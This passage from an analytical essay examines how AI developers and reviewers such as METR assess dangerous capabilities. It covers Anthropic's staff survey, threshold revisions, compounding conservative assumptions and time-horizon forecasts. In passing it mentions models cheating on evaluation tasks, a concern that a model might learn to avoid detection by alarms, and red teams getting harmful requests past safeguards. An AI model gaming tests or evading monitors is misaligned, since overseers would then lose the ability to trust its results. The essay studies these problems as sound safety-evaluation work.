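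Opus 4.6 scored too close to the top of most of the relevant tests for them to measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

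Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had lowered their estimates on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

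It is reasonable to ask people what they meant by a surprising answer, but Anthropic asked only the people whose answers were alarming. Suppose that six of 16 people really think a model could replace a researcher and ten think it couldn't, but two people in each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people still say yes and ten say no. If the assessors then contact only the six who said yes, they find the two who misread the question and lower the count to four. The correct count is still six, because two of the people who said no also misread the question.

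METR rated the selective follow-up as a minor issue. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. Someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 per cent. Sixteen direct answers of "below 50%" would therefore not have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people give any percentage.

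The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide about the threshold, and the main question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR called these issues and the small sample minor too. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had all agreed, up to 17 per cent of staff could still have disagreed, at 95 per cent confidence.

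METR also doubted that staff could judge the question well, because its own trials with programmers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that people could estimate how much more a model could do with better elicitation when they had not used it for long. A survey does not avoid the elicitation gap, since respondents have to guess its size.

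The rest of the argument also had gaps. A model that cannot fully automate AI research could still speed it up dramatically by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields without arguing that it would be automated first.

The answer options, the follow-up and the wording all made the model more likely to look safe, so none of them is conservative for a rule-out.

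### A weak argument for a conclusion that METR accepted

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research by itself in the key fields, and there had been no credible public reports of the model automating one. Private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also pointed to a lower risk, but METR considered outside evidence necessary.

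METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion more than it supports the way Anthropic reached it. The months of public use came too late to inform the decision to release the model. A model that a company uses only internally has no such public record.

METR assessed five of the report's main claims. It agreed with four and was uncertain about the fifth, that a model's inability to fully automate research is enough to make the risk low, though it found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the five.

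Other evidence on whether developers' reports support their claims is limited but similar. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found only weak support for the claims that mattered most in deployment. The forum post on AI companies' evaluation reports argued that they usually don't explain how the results justify the conclusions. These cases don't show that the models were dangerous, and they are too few to represent the industry. Companies that invite outside reviewers may also produce better reports than those that don't.

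### When assessors can dismiss an alarm

If they have time, assessors should investigate an alarm before acting on it, because some alarms are false. The investigation should be one that could confirm the alarm if it were real.

Suppose one in five models is dangerous, and a test raises an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of safe ones. The table compares four ways of handling the alarms.

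| What assessors do with alarms | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 20% | 70% | 6.7% |
| Recheck them carefully | 28% | 94% | 6.9% |
| Dismiss half at random | 60% | 85% | 15% |
| Dismiss them all | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The careful recheck dismisses 80 per cent of false alarms and 10 per cent of true ones. This cuts the share of safe models that are falsely flagged from 30 per cent to 6 per cent, and barely increases the chance that a cleared model is dangerous. Dismissing alarms at random makes the test much less useful. If assessors dismiss every alarm, a cleared model still has a one in five chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test.

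METR's review does not record any of the five people in Anthropic's survey standing by an alarming answer. They may all have misunderstood the question, or the follow-up may have made it hard for them to keep disagreeing. Either explanation fits the result, and the published record does not show which is right.

Anthropic did disclose the five original answers in its system card. This helps a great deal, because readers can judge the reasons for dismissing the raw result instead of having to trust the assessors' conclusion.

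### The threshold in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used an updated threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. The doubling counts only if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it and the trend would likely lead to further acceleration.

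The policy compares the current pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI was helping much. Suppose a measure of capability normally rose by 10 points a year, rose by 12 a year in its best period, and now rises by 22. Progress is 2.2 times the normal pace but only 1.8 times the fastest. Comparing with the fastest period avoids a false alarm when progress is only recovering from a slow spell, but it also makes it easier to conclude that the threshold has not been reached.

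Anthropic stated in the public version of the August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

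Anthropic thought its estimate of 1.97 was probably too high, but the estimate was only 1.5 per cent below 2, the threshold at which the pace would have doubled. Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that the estimate was too high and a 40 per cent chance that it was too low. There would then be a nearly 40 per cent chance that the true figure was over the threshold. Anthropic could therefore have been right about the likely direction of the error and still have had little basis for saying "not yet".

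The choice of data also affects the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders could easily overlook the omission of those models because they may not know that the models exist.

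METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the public wording. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

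Early-warning thresholds are meant to leave time to prepare, so a company can cross one while the risk is still low. Because the risk is low, the company may be tempted to treat the crossing as a false alarm and conclude that the threshold was too sensitive. If it does this every time, it will never use the warning to prepare.

METR published a separate study of Anthropic's progress up to October. Most of the team thought capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the increase to AI by October, with substantial uncertainty. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took these findings to show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take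 part in the study.

### Reasons to revise a threshold

Anthropic has long argued that it needs to be able to revise its policy. Anthropic (2026) says that governance in such a fast-changing field should be iterative. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the policy's third version, Karnofsky (2026) notes that the company could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

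Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold. They write it before they know how models will develop, so it may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic found that many models met a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons. A warning that nearly every model sets off cannot distinguish the dangerous ones, and people will learn to ignore it. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research also covers rapid progress without full automation, which METR had criticised its February argument for omitting.

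But a revision can also remove an alarm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the novel-weapons threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be better, but under the old wording this result would have been alarming rather than reassuring.

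Critics object more strongly to the loss of earlier commitments. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards each level of capability would require. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic abandoned commitments including a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

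A developer can revise a threshold without weakening the evidence if its reasons do not depend on the latest score. It should also report the result under both the old and new wording, and explain what the old wording would have required. Anthropic has done part of this by publishing a marked-up copy of the changes with each revision and being open about the literal reading of its weapons threshold. But frequent revisions still make the policy harder to use as a check on the company, and versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 took effect within ten weeks of one another in 2026.

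### Anthropic declares the threshold met

In an amendment to the prospectus it had filed with the US financial regulator, Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. This is important evidence in the company's favour, because it shows that the threshold could be reached in practice.

Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The day before, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole.

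Forecasts can give an earlier warning than benchmarks, which show faster progress only after the research has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

The use premise also depends on what Anthropic does next. In its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by people and models, and assess alignment systematically. It also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own. In the November filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

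### Commitments made before testing

Developers can protect themselves against both habits by deciding what each result will mean before they see it. For the pace of AI research, a developer might have made these commitments:

- If the factor is below 1.5, continue and measure again in three months.
- If it is between 1.5 and 2, ask outsiders to review the evidence and begin preparing stronger safeguards.
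- If it is 2 or more, put those safeguards into use.

An estimate of 1.97 would then have led to a review and preparations, whether or not anyone thought it was slightly too high. The exact numbers matter less than having an intermediate response, because a single cut-off makes a major decision depend on a difference too small for the measurement to detect. The developer should also decide in advance which baseline to use, which models to include and how to treat missing answers. Otherwise it could keep the threshold but change the calculation.

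Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, if a model needed stronger safeguards, the company would upgrade them and carry out a further capability assessment in parallel. A developer could respond to any uncertain alarm this way, taking precautions first and relaxing them if the investigation shows that the alarm was false. The precautions would then protect people while the developer investigates.

Commitments to act on alarms should also make an exception for meaningless alarms produced by a broken test. The developer can list beforehand the faults that would invalidate a result, and apply the list to low scores as well as high ones.

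### Equal scrutiny and outside review

Assessors should search for errors fairly by reviewing the same share of passes and failures against the same criteria and, where possible, hiding the original grade from reviewers. Anthropic could have contacted all 16 people in its survey instead of five, which would have taken only 11 more conversations.

A written list of defeaters helps people look for errors they might otherwise avoid looking for. METR used an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A list is much less useful if admitting a problem has no effect on the conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic conceded versions of several objections in August without changing its conclusions. For each defeater, assessors should therefore state which way it would move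 the result, how far, and whether the conclusion would still hold.

Outside reviewers have less reason to explain away an alarm, and they can catch mistakes that a developer has missed. After METR reviewed the February report, it expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey and to add that the improvements were only "modest".

Reviewers are less useful if the developer controls what they can see or publish. Anthropic could veto publication of the February review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. It had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and again made no redactions. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

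METR had much better access for its study of Anthropic's progress, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. It also controlled its own methods and conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

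Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, because publishing more might speed up the progress that the threshold is supposed to warn about. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. One way to check it without publishing more would be to let a second group of reviewers see the same private evidence and reach its own conclusion.

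## Combining conservative assumptions and checking the total

Assessors who report every error fairly still have to combine the errors into one conclusion. They often reason that if each step of an assessment is conservative, the whole assessment must be too. This holds only if the assessment leaves out nothing important and every step is conservative with respect to the same conclusion.

Suppose assessors estimate a risk by multiplying three factors, and they overstate each one twofold. Together, the overstatements raise the estimate eightfold (2 × 2 × 2). But if the assessors also left out a fourth factor that makes the risk ten times greater, their estimate is still too low, at 80 per cent of the true risk.

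Multiplying conservative assumptions can also make an assessment far too cautious. The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, warns that analysts can reach absurdly high results this way without noticing. In its example of a radioactive release, three factors are each set ten times worse than the best estimate, which together overstate the dose a thousandfold. A plant whose true dose was a 500th of the limit would then appear to exceed the limit.

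Moderately conservative assumptions compound when they are multiplied. Suppose analysts multiply three factors, choosing for each a value that the true one has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If the factors are independent and equally uncertain, and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the true product has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of exceeding the calculated one. Analysts who wanted 95 per cent confidence therefore have about 99.8 per cent, but that figure covers only the three uncertainties they thought of.

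### Fixed rules and best estimates in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long debated how to build caution into a calculation. In January 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission issued requirements for the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core after it loses its normal coolant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the commission's regulatory work in 1975, operators could at first use only the method in Appendix K of the regulations, which describes about 40 required and acceptable features. One feature, listed in *Appendix K to Part 50* (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations), is the assumption that the reactor had been running at no less than 1.02 times its licensed power. This generally makes the core harder to cool, because a reactor that has run at higher power gives off more heat after it shuts down.

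Such rules partly made up for a lack of knowledge. Analysts relied on conservative models and inputs mostly because they had little data and limited computing power (D'Auria, 2010, *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*). As both improved, many countries moved towards realistic calculations that evaluated the uncertainties. The NRC (1988) changed its rules after considerable research on core cooling. Operators may now use a best estimate, but the eCFR text requires them to assess the uncertainties in their method and inputs, and to show a high probability that the reactor would stay within its limits. They can still choose Appendix K. The current International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide also covers an approach that combines conservative and realistic methods.

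A fixed rule is easy to check, but it can be conservative about the wrong thing. For example, no single figure for the pressure inside a reactor's containment building during an accident is conservative for every safety question. Engineers should assume a high pressure when checking whether the building would burst, but a low one when checking whether emergency water would refill the core quickly enough, because higher pressure helps the water get in.

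Even assuming high power can make the calculated fuel temperature too low. After a small leak, a hotter core boils more of the remaining water, and the froth can rise and cover fuel that would otherwise be exposed. The Safety Directors Forum guide describes how overstating the danger of an accident can also cause harm outside the calculation. It can lead a plant to require more inspections, which expose maintenance workers to radiation over many years, and the extra dose may outweigh the benefit.

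METR's time horizons have a similar problem. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, so predicted success fell too slowly as tasks got longer. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The mistake had therefore overstated what these models could do half the time, which is conservative for a rule-out based on that measure. But it had generally made the 80 per cent horizons too low, so it was not conservative for a rule-out based on what a model can do reliably.

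METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used both kinds of argument. METR expected the 80 per cent horizon to be about a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, so a 50 per cent horizon of 20 hours implied an 80 per cent horizon of about 5 hours. It inferred that agents would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. METR later found that reasonable alternative curves can double a recent model's 80 per cent horizon. An error that large would raise the 5-hour estimate to 10 hours, which is longer than a working day.

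### When more good news lowers confidence

Adding favourable evidence does not always make a conclusion safer. *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a safety case with two lines of evidence, testing and verification. In one plausible example, the second line cuts the remaining doubt to a third. In other cases, an entirely favourable second line leaves less confidence than the first line alone. The paper takes no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

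A simpler example shows how good news can have this effect. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. On each trial, a working alarm has a 50 per cent chance of going off if the model is dangerous and a 10 per cent chance if it is safe. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the alarm is broken, in which case it never goes off.

| Trials in a row without an alarm | Probability that the model is safe |
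|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 84% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 30 | 58% |

The first few quiet trials are reassuring, because a dangerous model would probably have set off a working alarm. But even a safe model should cause an occasional false alarm. After 30 quiet trials, the most likely explanation is that the alarm is broken, and a broken alarm provides no evidence about the model.

METR is concerned, for similar reasons, that a much better-behaved successor to GPT-5.6 Sol might have learned to avoid detection. Assessors can address the simple version of this problem by planting known failures and checking that the alarm catches them. If they could be sure the alarm worked, 20 trials without it going off would mean the model was almost certainly safe.

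### METR's six-month forecast

METR's forecast from November 2025 is a good example of how to combine cautious choices. METR wanted an upper bound on the time horizons that OpenAI's models might reach over the next six months, and calculated it in three steps:

- It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models, together with a range of plausible starting points for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
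- It moved each starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release.
- For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of all the projections.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured 2 hours 42 minutes. A rough calculation shows where the increase came from. If time horizons double every four months (the faster of the two trends METR considered), 150 days of growth would raise the estimate to about 6.3 hours. Moving the start back 60 days would raise it further, to about 8.9 hours. The high percentile accounts for the rest.

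METR sensibly took the percentile at the end. Combining the top of its interval for the starting point (5 hours 50 minutes) with the four-month doubling time and the 60-day shift would have given about 19 hours. Resampling the starting point and growth rate together gives such combinations only as much weight as the data support.

METR later published these estimates of 50 per cent time horizons, with cheating counted as failure.

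| Model | Developer | Added to METR's chart | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 5 h 42 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | April 2026 | 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Anthropic | May 2026 | at least 16 h |

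By April, no OpenAI model on the chart had reached half the projected upper bound. Anthropic's models did much better, and Mythos Preview probably exceeded the bound. A reader who took the projection as a forecast for the whole industry would have been misled, though these results do not refute it as a forecast about OpenAI.

The comparison is not exact, because METR switched to a larger set of tasks in early 2026. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a time horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes on the new set, about 1.5 times the original figure. Scaled by the same factor, the forecast would have been nearly 20 hours. OpenAI's models would then be even further below the bound, and it is unclear whether Mythos Preview exceeded it, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

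The forecast also covered models that OpenAI had not yet released. METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June so, allowing the same 60 days, OpenAI could have had an equally capable model in late April. Sol's result of 11.3 hours is within the forecast only if cheating counts as failure.

All of this caution addressed uncertainty within the trend. METR made no allowance for a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power, and said that either could break the trend. A break of this kind is the omitted factor from the example at the start of the section, and resampling past data cannot show how large it would be. METR supported its final bound of 20 hours partly with confidential information from OpenAI, which outsiders cannot check.

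Other forecasts from the same period show how quickly a reasonable range can become outdated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writing for Planned Obsolescence revisited predictions from 14 January 2026. The median guess for the best time horizon at year-end had been 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the employee raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours. The employee called the January forecasts "much too conservative", meaning too low. In a safety argument, a conservative forecast of capability would be too high, so readers need to check which meaning an author intends.

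### Caution in an uplift model

Some assessments combine their assumptions in a formula. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer cannot make an inability argument, so it argues that its safeguards keep the risk low.

A red team first measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer then adds that delay to the time an attacker would otherwise need. Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model would reach a 5 per cent chance of success after 20 days of work. If getting the same requests past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker reaches 5 per cent only after 50 days. Many attackers would give up before then, so experts also estimate how long attackers persist.

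Averaging over the different lengths of time that attackers persist gives an overall chance of success per attempt. The uplift is then

attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the model − chance without it).

Overstating the number of attempts or the damage makes the uplift look larger, if the model helps attackers at all. Overstating the chance of success *without* the model makes the uplift look smaller, because the formula subtracts it. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each success would kill 1,000 people, and the chance of success is 3 per cent with the model and 1 per cent without it. The model then adds 200 expected deaths a year. If experts who want to be careful about terrorism put the chance without the model at 2.5 per cent, the estimate falls to 50. With a threshold of 100, the model would pass when it should fail.

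Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, but say that all of them can be made conservative. To do this, the developer has to work out the safe direction for each assumption separately, rather than just telling experts to assume the worst about the world.

### The cost of too much caution

Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. A developer that restricts a harmless model deprives people of its uses, and may pay less attention to a justified alarm about a later model. The Safety Directors Forum guide lists similar problems with overly conservative nuclear safety cases. They become large and expensive, identify shortfalls that similar plants don't have, and lose credibility with the people meant to use them. A complicated safety case can also delay dismantling an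 old plant, which prolongs the hazard.

Excess caution can also make it harder to tell which risks are greatest. If assessors inflate one risk a hundredfold and estimate another realistically, they may spend their effort on the wrong one. Developers can avoid some of this distortion with more realistic tests, but these take longer. For instance, Clymer and colleagues let the red team tackle harmful requests in any order, though real attackers would need answers in a useful sequence. The developer could instead study that sequence and test the requests in roughly that order.

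The guide recommends replacing unquantified caution with a visible margin. It also endorses a regulatory principle that safety cases should identify areas of optimism and uncertainty, and their significance, as well as any claimed conservatism. AI assessors who list only the ways their test overstated the danger would not meet that standard.

### How large would an opposite error have to be?

A useful check on the total is to calculate how large an error in the dangerous direction would be needed to reverse the conclusion. That error was 20 points in the worked example from the first section, which had a score of 45, a threshold of 60 and an estimated 5 points of contamination.

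The assessors then have to decide whether an error of 20 points is plausible. Known elicitation gaps suggest that it is. For example, better scaffolding once raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark by 66 percentage points. So without evidence of good elicitation, a 20-point allowance is too small to confidently rule out the capability, even though the score is well below the threshold. The allowance also depends partly on the contamination estimate. If contamination added nothing, an error of 15 points would be enough to reach the threshold.

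Applied to METR's forecast, the same check shows that an omitted factor of about 1.5 would have raised the projection from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours. Two scoring choices could have had a larger effect. Excluding the seven faulty tasks and counting cheating as success raised the starting point from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes. If the projection grew in proportion, it would have been about 26 hours.

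That would have invalidated METR's 20-hour bound, but not necessarily its conclusion. METR judged that 20 hours was too low for either danger, but didn't say what time horizon would be high enough. Readers can therefore calculate how large an error would invalidate the bound, but not how large it would have to be to mean the models were dangerous.

Clymer and colleagues give both figures needed for such a check in one of their simulations, in which someone publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards. The risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, and the developer needs one month to respond. The developer could therefore take up to two months longer than planned before the risk became unacceptable, although the inputs are only illustrative.

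### A range for each error

Assessors can learn more by giving each error a range, including errors that might go either way. Suppose that in the worked example contamination added between 2 and 8 points, weak elicitation hid between 0 and 25, and the judge's errors moved the score by up to 3 points in either direction. The highest possible true level is then

45 − 2 + 25 + 3 = 71,

and the lowest is 45 − 8 + 0 − 3 = 34. The threshold of 60 is inside this range, so the assessors cannot rule the capability out. All the errors are unlikely to be at their worst at once, but the assessors would need evidence about how they are related before relying on a narrower range.

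The assessors can also use the ranges to decide what to investigate next. Finding that contamination added exactly 5 points would lower the maximum only from 71 to 68. If further training and better tools showed that weak elicitation hid no more than 10 points, the maximum would fall to 56, and the assessors could rule the capability out.

METR did a similar exercise for its time horizons in March 2026. The table shows how much the estimates for recent models might change if METR corrected each source of error or made a different reasonable choice.

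| Source of uncertainty | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of 2 either way | Also uncertain either way |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by as much as 100% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, little change for most models | Down for most recent models |
| Errors in task lengths | Down about 30% (possibly 0 to 60%) | Up about 20% (possibly 0 to 50%) |

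Three of the four rows suggest that METR's 50 per cent horizon for Opus 4.6 was too high. Those three are not enough to call the estimate conservative, because the choice of tasks can move it either way by enough to outweigh any one of the others. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty.

The corrections also overlap, so assessors cannot just multiply them. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in task lengths lowered the original estimate by 36 per cent. Multiplying the two reductions would give about 4 hours 36 minutes, but when METR made both corrections and refitted the curve, it got 5 hours 20 minutes. METR stresses that the correction for task lengths is very uncertain.

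Recalculating can show that an error has the opposite effect from the one assessors expected. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve its record, its 50 per cent time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved its 50 per cent point to longer tasks. If a fault in the test had caused those failures, it would have made the model look more capable on this measure, though most assessors would have assumed the opposite.

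### Errors whose direction is proved

In some fields, engineers can prove which way an error goes, as with the lower-bound theorem for structures. If an engineer can find any pattern of internal forces that balances a load without exceeding the material's strength at any point, the structure can carry at least that load. The real forces may follow a different pattern, but that mistake can only lead the engineer to understate the strength. For instance, a steel beam built into walls at both ends can carry twice the evenly spread load that an engineer would calculate by assuming it just rests on supports.

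The proof applies only if the material bends without breaking and the structure does not buckle or change shape much before it reaches its full strength. A glass beam could shatter under a load that is safe according to the same calculation. Even when the direction of an error has been proved, someone still has to check that the proof's conditions hold.

Some programs that search for software errors offer a similar guarantee. They examine a set of possible behaviours that includes everything the software could do, plus some things it could not. If the set contains no errors of a given kind, the software has none either. Suppose a program calculates *x* − *x* + 1 and divides by the result, where *x* is between 1 and 10. The result is always 1, but an analysis that tracks only the range of each term puts it anywhere from −8 to 10. Because that range includes zero, the analysis falsely warns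 of division by zero. It will not miss a real division by zero as long as its description of the programming language is correct.

The direction of the error can also be proved for parts of an AI evaluation. Counting every disputed run as a success, or leaving in every output that a judge accepted, cannot give a lower success rate than scoring them correctly. This guarantee covers the success rate on the runs that took place, not what the model would have done with a better prompt. It also may not hold after a further calculation, as the flattened curve for Opus 4.6 shows.

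Taking the best result on each task from several software set-ups likewise gives a score at least as high as any one of them achieved. METR's imaginary agent combined results in this way, and its time horizon rose to 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. This is an upper bound on the tested agents' performance, but an untested agent could do better.

Red teams come closest to the guarantee program analysis offers. Clymer and colleagues want their red team to have every resource and option a novice attacker would have, and preferably more. The best attack available to the red team is then at least as good as the best one available to a novice. But a red team tries only the attacks its members think of, while a program analysis covers every behaviour in its set. The developer therefore still needs evidence that the red team's members are skilled and motivated enough to find what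 an attacker would find.
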